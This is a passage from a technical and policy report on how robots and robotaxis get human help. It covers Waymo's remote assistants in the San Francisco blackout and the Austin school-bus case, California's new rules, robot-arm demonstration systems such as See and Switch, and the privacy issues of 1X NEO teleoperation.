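The mushroom example shows why an alarm should come before contact. If the gripper is still in the air, a false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds, and a correct one leaves time for another attempt. After contact, the plate may already be broken, and stopping may leave the gripper pressing on it. A retry can make things worse if the object has moved or been damaged.

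The speed of detection matters for the same reason. In one of Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated settings, the policy planned 0.4 seconds of motion at a time, and the failure score was ready before that motion began. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second would cover 10 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, and almost 60 in the 2.3 seconds that Park and colleagues' vision-language monitor needed for a check. The arm also needs time to brake, so even an early alarm cannot replace a simple limit on force, like the one on Curiosity's arm.

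An alarm does not show whether the robot lacks a suitable skill or has failed at one it has. Someone still has to examine the run and decide whether the policy needs more training. Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest using people's corrections to train both the policy and its monitor. The monitor would need retraining anyway, because retraining a policy can change its internal features. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two versions of the same policy. Training a new detector takes seconds or minutes, but engineers first need to collect and label new runs, including enough failures for it to learn from.

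## Waymo's remote assistants and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 3,000 driverless cars in six US cities in February 2026, and about 70 people on duty at any time to respond to the cars' requests for help. A person can handle most requests in seconds. But during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that, by Waymo's account, responses were delayed and the delays added to the congestion.

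### Advice without control

Waymo's rule is that the software in the car does all the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistants give advice that the software can use or reject. The company gave details in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies in February 2026 how they used remote staff.

A car sends a request when it detects an ambiguous situation, sometimes even though its software could continue without help. The request goes to an available assistant who is certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean or whether anyone is still inside. For harder ones, the assistant may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride across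 it. After responding, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

The car keeps working on the problem while it waits for a remote assistant. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

In this report's terms, the cars send requests for confirmation and for advice, but nobody takes over. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to a takeover. If a car has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at two miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to ten miles an hour as a last resort.

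About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and one abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the longer delay as a safety risk. The risk would be serious if the assistants were steering, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a question that takes a person several seconds to read and answer. The car is responsible for avoiding collisions while it waits.

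Markey's stronger complaint is that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. But it would show how close the assistants are to getting more requests than they can answer.

### Seven thousand dark signals

The power cut began with a fire at a substation. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark on several main roads, and police had to direct traffic.

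Waymo's cars already treated a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. This precaution dated from when Waymo had far fewer cars, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came faster than the assistants could answer them.

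Videos showed some cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights flashing and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. City officials had trouble reaching the company that evening and got through only after the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called it himself. Waymo later apologised for this at a City Hall hearing.

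The cars had the skill to cross intersections during the blackout, and it worked thousands of times that day. But in some cases a car needed a remote assistant's confirmation before crossing, and the assistants were busy with other cars.

### Overload or lost signal

Waymo's explanation is that its staff received too many requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports another, that the 5G mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. According to CBS News, most pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, waiting for instructions.

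Lost coverage and overloaded assistants are different failures. A car without a connection cannot send a request, so it cannot add to a backlog. If Waymo's assistants were overwhelmed, many cars must still have been in contact. Both failures could have happened, in different districts or at different times of the evening. Waymo did not mention lost coverage in its account, and it repeated at the hearing that the system had been overwhelmed. The overload explanation is therefore better supported, although it relies on Waymo's word.

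Waymo also says in its letter that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. This matches what CBS News reported about most of the cars, but not about those in the junctions. Those cars may have been connected and waiting in the queue, or may have lost the connection while waiting.

The figure of 63 needs some caution, because CBS News did not report who had counted the cases, how long each stop lasted, or whether the same car could appear more than once. It is less than 1% of the 7,000 crossings, but that percentage is not a failure rate, because the 63 are only the stops that somebody reported. In a 2023 letter quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority likewise said it believed that reports covered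 only a fraction of earlier stops, some of which had lasted for hours.

### How a queue grows

Waymo keeps its request numbers secret, so any calculation has to use assumed figures. If 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting.

A car that requests help at that moment will wait about 4.3 minutes (600 divided by 140). Even if new requests then fall to 100 a minute, the assistants will need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

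A common way to check whether there are enough staff is to calculate their utilisation, the share of their time that they spend helping:

utilisation = N × intervention time / autonomous time

Here N is the number of cars per assistant, intervention time is how long one request takes, and autonomous time is how long a car drives between requests. In December 2025 Waymo had just over 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each of 70 assistants. If every car requests help once an hour and each request takes half a minute, utilisation is 36 × 0.5 / 60, or 30%.

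In a hypothetical blackout affecting 500 of the 2,500 cars, each affected car requests help every three minutes, while the others still request it once an hour.

| Assumed situation | Requests a minute | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 42 | 30% |
| Hour with the blackout | 200 | 143% |
| Average for a day with two blackout hours | 55 | 39% |

The company had far too few assistants during the two critical hours, though it would have seemed to have more than enough judging by the daily average alone.

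The average number of busy assistants is a good guide to staffing only when cars' requests are independent. In a blackout they are not, because the same power cut darkens neighbouring signals. At 42 requests a minute, about 21 assistants are busy on average. If requests were independent, this number would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6, the square root of 21. More than 35 assistants would rarely be busy at once, so half the staff would seem unnecessary.

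The calculation that gave 600 waiting requests exaggerates in one way, because it assumes that new requests keep arriving at the same rate. A car waiting for an answer doesn't ask again. If each of the 500 cars drives for three minutes after an answer before asking again, the queue stops growing when about 180 of them are waiting or being helped, each for about 100 seconds. The assistants are working no faster, and the queue levels off only because about a third of the affected cars have stopped moving. On a real street it could be worse, since a stopped car holds up the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis that may then ask for help.

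Requests that turn out to be unnecessary take up the assistants' time as well, just as a runtime monitor's false alarms do.

### Why warehouses are easier

A parcel that bursts in one depot does not affect parcels in another, so the calls that reach Plus One Robotics' Crew Chiefs should mostly be unrelated and seldom come at once. However, many arms could stop together because of a faulty software update, a failed network connection, or a new kind of packaging that a large customer introduces everywhere on the same day.

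When calls do coincide, the arms can usually wait without harm. Plus One Robotics' *Robots "Over There"* limits its approach to robots that can pause, ask a person and then resume, and gives a car at 85 miles an hour as an example of an unsuitable machine. Plus One sells the product it is describing, but the distinction is sensible. Waymo's cars avoid that problem because they do not need a person for split-second driving, but they have nowhere safe to pause when a question comes up in the middle of a junction.

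The same essay predicts that robots will ask for help less often as they learn, because each answer makes the robot more confident in similar situations. It argues for delivering 95% autonomy now and having robots learn the rest on the job. For a robotaxi fleet, the remaining 5% is harder to manage if the requests for help all come in the same hour.

In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu also halted together in traffic in another city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

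One remedy is to match the size of the fleet to the staff available. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will offer fewer rides, call in more people or move requests to another centre. This should help when demand builds slowly, but in a sudden blackout the cars are already on the road, and offering fewer rides does not remove them.

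### An update for every car

By 23 December, three days after the power cut, Waymo had announced a software update for the whole fleet. It gives each car information about local power cuts so that it can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively".

Before the update, a car that reached a dark signal had to work out largely on its own whether the power was out or it had misread the scene. If a car has information that the district has no electricity, it has a good explanation for the dark signal and less reason to request help. The cars could already treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the update changed the conditions under which they could do so without a person. Waymo made this change for thousands of cars, and an operator using FlexBE could make a similar one for a single robot by lowering the autonomy level that a transition requires.

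The update can save cars from having to query remote assistants at dark junctions in the next power cut, but a mistake in it would affect every car. For example, police directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that treated one of these as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals.

Waymo wrote to Markey that it checks every software release to confirm that the cars handle assistants' suggestions as designed, but its account of the blackout does not describe how it tested this update. The company both wrote and approved the new behaviour. It promised that the cars would be more decisive, but not that they would never again ask for help at a dark signal.

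### A wrong answer in Austin

Another Waymo update shows that a fleet-wide fix can be incomplete. According to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials said the company's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. The following month, Austin's school district reported two more cases.

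The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three ordinary cars then drove past in the lane next to the bus.

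The Waymo car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody crashed. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the investigation into the cause continues.

The car was right to stop, but the person's incorrect answer then led it to make a mistake. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover such errors because it assumes that people always answer correctly.

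Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, but more for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors give it a reason to refuse. The car in Austin asked for help because it could not tell on its own whether the signals were active, so it had little evidence to check the answer against.

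The wording of the question may also have mattered. A person could answer "No" because the vehicle is not a school bus or because its signals are off, and the software cannot distinguish the two. Two separate questions would have exposed a mistake about the vehicle. The software could also require a second assistant to agree before the car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would take perhaps half a minute, and the car was already stopped.

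Markey's report suggests that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might have contributed, but the NTSB has not reported either factor. The assistant was in Michigan, so the centres in the Philippines were not involved.

If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certificate until they have had more training. It judges assistants on both speed and accuracy. A company needs to know both, but the pressure to be quick is greatest when the queue is long, which is also when a careless answer is most likely.

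Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the December recall had not fully solved the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The January cases support his conclusion, but they do not show whether the update reduced the number of illegal passes, since that would require comparing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

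### More people or fewer questions

Koopman also saw the blackout as a warning, and Cyprus Mail quoted him as saying that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operation and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. In her view, remote staff are there for when the car does not respond as it should. She and Koopman both want companies whose fleets pass a certain size to meet extra permit conditions.

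Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. He argued that less human interference would make the cars safer.

California's rules only partly support him. The 2018 regulations required a communication link so that a remote operator could track the car's location and condition and talk to passengers. As the State Assembly's briefing summarises them, they did not specify 5G or require a car to wait in a junction for an answer. Waymo described the confirmation requests as its own precaution.

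Riggs's general point is stronger. If each request takes 30 seconds, answering 200 a minute would take 100 assistants, and the extra 30 would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. An update that cut requests by a third would let the existing assistants keep up. In Austin, too, the car would have stayed within the law if it had remained stopped without requesting help.

But engineers can write such an update only for a situation they have thought of. After an earthquake, dark signals might be combined with rubble, damaged roads and a failed mobile network, and the cars would probably need help with many problems that no update covered. This is a reason to keep spare staff, as Cummings proposes, and to make sure that a car can get out of the way by itself if assistants are too busy or cannot reach it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks are designed to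 pull safely off the road if nobody responds.

### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials close an area electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, speed, operating area or weather conditions. Previously, it could only suspend or withdraw a permit.

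Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The new rules also require companies to report every "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car stood still and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. These reports could provide a better count than the 63 cases from the blackout, but they cover only cars that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone collects them or drives them, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for five minutes and drives away after a remote assistant responds does not seem to count. The Assembly's briefing says that Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the blackout, so many of those stops might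 have gone unreported under these rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from July 2028. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies must have technicians nearby who can move a stuck car, and must tell local governments where their cars are if a whole fleet fails. A city can seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

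The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States. Waymo maintains that it has no remote drivers, only assistants, so the requirement may not apply to its centres in the Philippines.

One provision comes close to addressing the problem of the blackout by requiring companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That should prevent an overloaded connection, but it does not guarantee that a person will be free to answer. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported in the spring that Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, had included limits on how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor. Legal 500's summary of the signed law lists no such limit.

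### The floods of November 2026

Waymo had already had trouble with flooded roads elsewhere. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into floodwater in Texas. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo issued an update but later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck, according to the mayor, cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one blocked a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park and another was disabled near a motorway. Waymo paused the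 service at about 11 a.m.

In May the cars had driven into the water, but in San Francisco several stopped at or in it. Waymo had tightened its weather limits after the May recall, which may have made the cars more cautious. Stopping is the safer mistake for a passenger, but it leaves cars standing in junctions until someone intervenes, as happened in the blackout.

One passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car stopped at a flooded junction. According to Infobae's summary of her account, remote staff moved the car into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. This sounds like remote driving, which Waymo says it does not do, but the car's software could equally have been following a path that an assistant suggested. The two would look the same to a passenger. The staff may also have used the tool for creeping forward at two miles an hour, although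 Waymo designed it for fast roads. Half an hour is much longer than the "matter of seconds" that Waymo gives as its average response.

The following week, with more storms and unusually high tides forecast, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars in their depots is a safe stop for the entire fleet and leaves the remote assistants with no queue of requests. But it depends on a forecast, and a substation fire or an earthquake would happen while the cars were already on the road.

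## See and Switch and the 1X NEO: a person demonstrates what the robot cannot do

Waymo's remote assistants can suggest a path, but the car must already know how to drive it. Advice like this doesn't help a robot arm that has never opened a door, because the arm doesn't have the motion it needs to follow the advice. Someone has to supply that motion, either by writing code, as Curiosity's engineers did, or by showing the robot what to do. A demonstration requires no programming, so the person who notices the problem can often give one on the spot.

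*See and Switch* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a person show a robot, in the middle of a task, how to do something it cannot do. The robot, a Franka arm with a camera near its gripper, works on a board of small test jobs. In one job, the arm picks up a probe, touches it to a contact point to measure a voltage and drops it into a bowl. On some runs, a small door covers the contact point.

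### A door in the way

The user first demonstrates the job with the door open, by pushing the arm along by hand, using a joystick or making hand gestures in front of a sensor. The software records the arm's position, the state of the gripper and the camera image at every moment, and the arm can then replay the recording. If the door is closed, a plain replay would drive the probe into it. See and Switch deals with the door in five steps:

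1. As the arm moves, a general-purpose vision network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the software compares it with images from earlier runs.
2. If the new image is too unlike the old ones, the arm pauses and the user decides whether anything is wrong.
3. If it is a false alarm, the user gives a thumbs-up or presses a button. The arm carries on, and the software adds the new images to the familiar ones.
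4. If the door really is in the way, the user demonstrates the rest of the job from that point, starting with opening the door.
5. The software cuts the original recording where the problem appeared and stores the demonstration as an alternative ending. The junction between the two is called a decision state.

The next time the arm reaches this junction, the software compares the view with images from both endings over about ten time steps, and the arm follows the ending that matches better. If neither matches well enough, the arm pauses again and the user can add a third. The software considers only the endings available at that junction, so it doesn't need to interpret the whole scene. It takes about 25 milliseconds to learn a new junction and less than four to assess an image, so the user can continue almost immediately.

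Vanc and colleagues built on an earlier system that used force readings to detect trouble. Those readings can reveal a closed door only when the arm hits it, whereas a camera can show the door beforehand.

The alarm threshold is based on the scores of the familiar images. In the tests, Vanc and colleagues set it so that about a tenth of those images would score below it. This method is simpler than KnowNo's calibration, but it provides no guarantee about false alarms on new runs.

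### Eight people teach the arm

Vanc and colleagues asked eight people, seven of them novices, to teach the arm three jobs with each of the three methods. The jobs were measuring the voltage, dropping a peg into a bowl from either of two starting places, and wrapping a cable that could start in different positions. The jobs had seven variants in total, which gave 168 demonstrations, and the arm replayed them in about 900 runs.

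The researchers had the participants raise the alarms themselves so that late or missed alarms would not distort the comparison of teaching methods. After each first demonstration, the researchers changed the scene so that the recording would fail, and the participant had to stop the arm as soon as the cause was visible to the camera. The researchers later tested the automatic alarm and the choice of ending on the recorded images.

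| Job and teaching method | Average length of demonstration | Success when a person chose the ending | Estimated success when software chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, by hand | 17 s | 93% | 81% |
| Peg, joystick | 26 s | 88% | 85% |
| Peg, gestures | 38 s | 88% | 83% |
| Probe, by hand | 20 s | 93% | 76% |
| Probe, joystick | 39 s | 76% | 56% |
| Probe, gestures | 42 s | 85% | 70% |
| Cable, by hand | 24 s | 70% | 62% |
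| Cable, joystick | 65 s | 60% | 51% |
| Cable, gestures | 75 s | 69% | 61% |

The last column is calculated, because the arm never completed these runs with the software in charge. Vanc and colleagues multiplied each successful run by the share of images for which the software picked the correct ending. The calculation leaves out errors by the automatic alarm, so real unattended runs would probably do worse.

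The software chose correctly 81% of the time with one training run for each ending, and 91% with three. When irrelevant objects were in view, the figures were 75% and 84%.

The automatic alarm was less dependable. The better version classified more than 90% of images correctly at only 47 of 79 junctions, and even 90% may be too low for an alarm that checks every image of a run. The test was also fairly undemanding, since the "anomalies" were variants the researchers had set up. A dropped tool or a stranger's hand might be easier or harder to detect.

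Guiding the arm by hand produced the shortest and smoothest demonstrations, but all eight participants said they preferred the joystick or gestures. Everyone used the methods in the same order, starting with hand guidance, so they may have preferred the later ones partly because they had become used to the jobs.

### What one demonstration can teach

A single demonstration can be enough to get the arm past the closed door, provided the door, the board and the probe are where they were during the demonstration. The arm replays a path and has not learned to open doors in general, so if someone moves the board a few centimetres, it will reach for the old place.

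The demonstration also doesn't identify which part of the picture mattered. The user knows that the door is the reason for the new ending, but the software has only a set of images to match, so a coffee cup that happened to be on the table during the lesson may also influence the choice. If the door is out of the camera's view, the images look the same whether it is open or closed, and more teaching from that viewpoint won't separate them. Vanc and colleagues suggest adding cameras or moving the existing one to get a better view.

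Another limitation is that paths cannot rejoin after they branch. Once the door is open, the remaining steps of measuring the voltage and dropping the probe into the bowl are the same as before, but the user has to demonstrate them again. This becomes tedious when several things can vary. If the door can be open or closed, and the peg and probe can each be present or missing, there are eight combinations, and each may need its own path to the end. If the bowl later moves, every path that ends there needs a new demonstration. A behaviour tree avoids this repetition because it checks whether the door is open and then continues with the same skills in either case.

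### A planner that requests a lesson

In See and Switch, the user decides what the new demonstration is for. A language model can also identify a missing skill and name it. *Lifelong Robot Learning with Human Assisted Language Planners* (Parakh, Fong and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a text description of the scene and a library of five Python functions. Four are for finding an object, picking it up, working out where it should go and putting it down. The fifth, `learn_skill`, requests a new skill.

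When the model's plan includes `learn_skill`, the model supplies a name and a short description for the new skill, and the software adds an empty function to the library. A person then demonstrates the motion for that function. Parakh and colleagues used a method called Neural Descriptor Fields, which typically needs five to ten demonstrations. It describes positions relative to an object's shape, so a skill taught on one mug can work on a different mug in a different position, which a replayed path cannot do. The method only works with rigid objects of a kind it already covers.

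In one test, Parakh and colleagues told a real arm to grasp a mug by its handle. The model called the "pick" function, which grasped the mug by the rim and finished without an error. The model put the mug back and requested a skill called `pick_mug_by_handle` only after a person typed that the mug had been picked up by the rim. After five demonstrations, the arm grasped the mug correctly. In another test, the arm had to lay a bottle sideways in a container so that it would fit on a low shelf. The arm stood the bottle upright, and the model again requested a new skill after a person described the result.

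Parakh and colleagues report that the model usually requested a missing skill without such prompting. The two failures still show that a robot can do the wrong thing when every function works as its programmer intended. "Pick" did something other than what the person had asked for, and an error signal from the gripper could not reveal that. The person therefore monitored the robot as it ran, as well as teaching it.

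The new function stays in the library for later tasks, and the model chooses it by its name and description. The model writes both before anyone gives the demonstrations. If the person teaches something slightly different, such as a grasp that works only on an empty mug, the description will be wrong and the model may later use the skill on a full one. A separate admission step could compare the description with what the person taught and add "mug empty" as a precondition.

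### Turning corrections into training data

To correct a VLA policy, engineers add the recording to its training data and retrain it. Retraining changes the whole network rather than adding a separate branch or function for the correction.

A person who demonstrates a task usually performs it well, so recordings of demonstrations contain few of the awkward situations that a clumsy robot creates. The policy then has little to imitate when the robot has knocked a cup sideways. DAgger, a training method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act and having an expert supply the right action in the situations it reaches, but an expert has to be available each time.

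Later systems try to use the expert's time better. ThriftyDAgger (2021) keeps human help within a set limit and requests it when a situation is novel or risky. Novelty and risk can occur separately. A new tablecloth makes a scene unfamiliar without making the job much harder, while a robot holding a familiar glass by its edge may be about to drop it. Sirius (2023) collects human interventions while robots are in use and gives them more weight when it retrains the policy, because interventions are short. If a person takes over for five seconds in a two-minute task, only about 4% of the recording shows the correction, and the other 96% would dominate the training if all of it were weighted equally.

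Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, try to do without the expert after the first lessons. People first teach a policy for the whole task and a separate short skill for each stage, such as opening a drawer, placing an object inside and closing the drawer. The robot then practises as follows:

1. The policy attempts the task, while a small network rates the current image together with the next 16 motions the policy proposes.
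2. If the rating falls below zero, the policy stops. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the scene and chooses a skill from the library.
3. The skill takes over from wherever the policy left the arm and the objects.
4. Gemini checks whether the skill has repaired the problem. If so, the policy resumes. If not, the robot tries the same skill again, up to three times in a run.
5. If the robot completes the task, the software keeps only the repairs that Gemini accepted. It leaves out the mistakes that led to them and retrains the policy on the rest.

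If three retries fail, the software discards the run without calling a person, so a stage stays unsolved if the library has no working skill for it. People only reset the scene between runs.

Rui and colleagues tested the trained policies without any of this assistance. On the drawer task, the original policy failed all 20 attempts and the improved one reached 12 successes in 20. They compared this with retraining on new human demonstrations of the same total length as the repairs:

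| Task | Measure | Repairs by the robot | More human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | Tasks completed | 83% | 80% |
| Put tape in a drawer | Tasks completed | 60% | 50% |
| Prepare a coffee | Average progress | 71% | 46% |
| Sweep six blocks | Average progress | 84% | 63% |

The differences for cubes and the drawer are one and two attempts, which could easily be chance. The gains for coffee and sweeping are larger than the statistical uncertainty that Rui and colleagues report, although they trained each method only once per task. The gains probably arise because the repairs start in situations where the policy had failed, while the human demonstrations repeat many parts it could already do.

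The skills repaired 70% to 77% of the failures on a single try. Rui and colleagues calculate that three tries should succeed at least 97% of the time, but this assumes that a failed try doesn't affect the next one's chances. Each retry starts with the objects where the previous try left them, so if the first knocks the tape off the table, the next two will probably fail. Gemini was also wrong about whether the task was complete in 5% to 10% of the cases checked, so some bad repairs could enter the training data.

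Their results also show that a few demonstrations teach little to a network with no related experience. After ten demonstrations of picking up a sponge, a policy grasped it only 5% of the time. A policy that had already learned from 150 demonstrations of picking up cubes reached 70% with the same ten. So whether one correction noticeably changes a policy depends largely on what it has already learned, and engineers can only find out by testing it.

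### The NEO at home

The robotics company 1X has built a consumer product, NEO, around human demonstration. NEO is a soft-bodied humanoid that is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000 or $499 a month. According to 1X's NEO product page, the robot works autonomously by default on a list of chores, at times its owner has chosen. For a chore the robot hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a remote 1X employee, called a 1X Expert.

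A neural network called Redwood controls the robot's walking and hand movements together, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a report by the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The report describes 1X videos in which the robot takes a mug to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away. The first owners should expect only basic tasks, and 1X will block all cooking at first.

It is hard to tell which chores the NEO already knows. When 1X launched the robot, it listed folding laundry among the chores that an owner can start with a button or a spoken command, but the product page uses laundry as its example of a job for Expert. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. This matters to buyers because the more chores the robot can do autonomously, the less often a stranger will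 need to see their home.

There is little independent evidence. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the robot completed no tasks on its own. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. SMARTmania gives timings from an early press test, probably the same one. Fetching a bottle of water from the refrigerator took over a minute, folding one garment took two minutes, and the robot nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

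That test took place six months before 1X announced full-scale production at its factory in Hayward, California, so it is weak evidence of how well the robots work now. In the April announcement, 1X (2026) wrote that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and home-testing programme, and that it planned to ship to customers during 2026. It is unclear whether any customer had received one by December. SMARTmania reports that buyers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027.

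### A chore by remote control

An Expert session is a takeover that the owner books in advance. The owner then admits the Expert with a spoken command or through the app. According to SMARTmania, the Expert is a 1X employee in the United States who sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level, and moves the robot using a virtual-reality headset. Light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while the Expert is connected. The owner can also control the robot remotely with their own headset.

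This arrangement relies largely on the owner to realise beforehand that the robot lacks a skill and will need help. It suits tasks that can wait, such as laundry, better than urgent ones, such as clearing up broken glass.

Steering a robot remotely also takes far more labour than giving short answers in a parcel depot. A Crew Chief can look after 20 or more robots, but an Expert can steer only one at a time. At two minutes a garment, folding 20 garments would occupy an Expert for 40 minutes. 1X says its factory can build 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, the company would need 250 Experts working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for breaks or higher demand in the evenings. The business therefore depends on the robots learning enough from these sessions to need fewer sessions later.

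1X says that a session teaches the robot while getting the job done. SMARTmania explains that each session improves the underlying model, and that homes are valuable for training because each has different objects in different places. The sponge experiment suggests that one session will seldom be enough for a new chore, though it may help if Redwood has already learned something similar. The owner approves an hour-long session with one employee, but 1X presumably makes the much larger decision of which recordings to train on and when the new version is good enough to send to people's homes.

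### What the owner agrees to

The privacy objection is that a stranger can use the robot to look around the home and handle things in it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raised the possibility that someone could ransack a house by remote control. In its published answers to customers, 1X says it uses data from real tasks to improve the robot's abilities and safety, but does not build profiles of its customers or sell the data. It also says anyone can opt out of contributing data.

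NEO owners can mark rooms the robot must not enter, and the software can blur people so that the operator doesn't see them. 1X says operators cannot take control without the homeowner's approval, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Each control has a drawback. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces leaves the dishes in the sink and the letters on the table visible. A robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it, even when no Expert is connected.

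1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has described the exchange more bluntly than the company does in its published answers. According to the Jerusalem Post, he said that the company would ask people who preordered the robot to agree to let operators look into their homes, and that it could not improve the product without the data. He also expected remote operators to do most of the work at first. SMARTmania reports that he calls the exchange a kind of social contract, but that the robot will work without data sharing.

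These statements are easier to reconcile if the owner decides separately whether an Expert may see the home live to do a chore and whether 1X may keep the recording and train on it. An owner who refuses to let 1X keep and train on the recording can still book an Expert, but this refusal doesn't limit what the Expert sees during the session. If operators do most of the early work, an owner who also refuses live viewing will have paid $20,000 for a robot that can't do much.

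1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which buyers accept when they pay the $200 deposit, do not mention remote operators or recordings. They refer buyers to a separate privacy policy and to Terms of Sale that 1X will present at purchase. Buyers can get the deposit back for up to 14 days after 1X invites them to buy, so they should have time to read the later terms before committing. Those terms ought to state how long 1X keeps recordings, who may watch them, and whether opting out also removes recordings already used for training.

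The owner's consent doesn't cover others in the house, such as visitors and children. They may not know that a change in the colour of the robot's ear rings means a person is in control. The Robot Report argued that 1X should openly sell the robot as a way for people to work remotely, since a "remote maid" is more practical than an autonomous one. It added that the company would then have to be upfront about when a person is in control. A spoken announcement at the start of each session would make this clearer than a light.

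### When the remote link fails

During a takeover, the connection can break while the robot is moving, a risk that a demonstration by hand doesn't have. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently after its operator disconnected.

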